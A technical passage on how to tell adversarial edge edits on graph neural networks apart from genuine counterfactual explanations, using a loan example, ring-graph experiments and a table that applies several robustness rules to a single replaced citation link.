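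One of Freiesleben's examples is a loan application. A model might have approved the loan if the applicant earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer, which is useful to know. It might also have approved it if the applicant had claimed to own two more pets, which is a way to cheat. The same search can return either change. (Freiesleben mentions a second, smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, while an attack only has to be close enough.)

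A good counterfactual on a graph is often an edit that changes the true label. Lucic and colleagues tested their method on artificial graphs, including trees with six-node rings attached, where the task is to tell whether a node belongs to a ring. They count an explanation as correct if it deletes only edges inside the ring, and they use this measure to confirm that their examples are not adversarial.

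Deleting an edge from a ring leaves a chain, so a model that then stops predicting a ring is correct if the label describes the edited graph. A definition that counts any changed prediction after one or two edits as a successful attack would include this case.

On these graphs, the method found a counterfactual for 79% of nodes, with 2.09 deletions on average, and 94% of the checkable explanations were correct. One deletion is enough to break a ring, so the average suggests that the model sometimes predicted the same class even after the ring was broken. This is weak evidence, since the average includes nodes outside the rings and the search can miss smaller edits.

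Attacks on graphs often add edges, while explanations mostly delete them. ATEX-CF, a method by Zhang and colleagues, combines the two approaches and suggests a fourth connection to the loan applicant Alice. It penalises implausible edits, such as large jumps in a node's degree, because advice to befriend a billionaire is of little use to her. But plausibility doesn't affect the correct answer. Under the bank's rule, a billionaire would count as a fourth connection just as a peer would, so approving Alice would be correct in either case.

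### One replaced link under every rule

Suppose a paper V in a citation graph the size of Cora has only one link, to a paper U on the same topic. An attacker deletes that link and connects V to W, a neighbour of U on a different topic. V's text stays the same, but the model switches its prediction for V to W's topic.

| Rule | Does it allow the edit? | Verdict on the new prediction |
|---|---|---|
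| Gold standard, if the text decides the label | yes | failure |
| Gold standard, if the neighbours decide the label | no | correct |
| Renumbering only | no, the graph's shape changes | none |
| Small modifications, one edit | no, it takes two | none |
| Small modifications, two edits within two hops | yes | failure |
| Degree plus two | yes, it uses two of three edits | failure |
| Local budget of one edit per node | no, V has two | none |
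| Degree and homophily tests | yes, in a graph this large | failure |
| Reference classifier, $K=1$ | no, the original class falls from 87% to 28% | correct |
| Reference classifier, $K=3$ | yes, the original class stays above 95% | failure |
| Counterfactual explanation | yes, if no smaller edit works | none |

The reference classifier's rows assume two classes and average features for V. "None" means that the rule excludes the edit without showing that the true label changed. For the counterfactual, it means that the rule doesn't consider whether the true label changed.

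If V is a fraudster's account instead of a paper, a security team should treat the new prediction as a failure, whatever the reference classifier predicts. The team should then consider how hard the swap was to make. Here it was easy, requiring two actions and perhaps W's consent. The team could give new links less weight, or have someone review accounts that replace all their links at once.

If an attacker replaces all of a node's direct links, the changed prediction may be the best one given the evidence the model now has. An evaluator with no outside source for the node's label should therefore leave that node out of the headline attack success rate. It makes sense to report such nodes separately and to compare the model with one that ignores edges.

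For a scientist, the changed prediction shows that changing one link can outweigh the evidence in V's words. It is hard to tell on Cora whether the model gives links too much weight, but this can be tested on artificial graphs. For a node with average features, a model should change its prediction after this edit at $K=1$ and keep the same prediction at $K=3$. A model that changes its prediction at both values relies too much on links, while one that changes it at neither relies on them too little.
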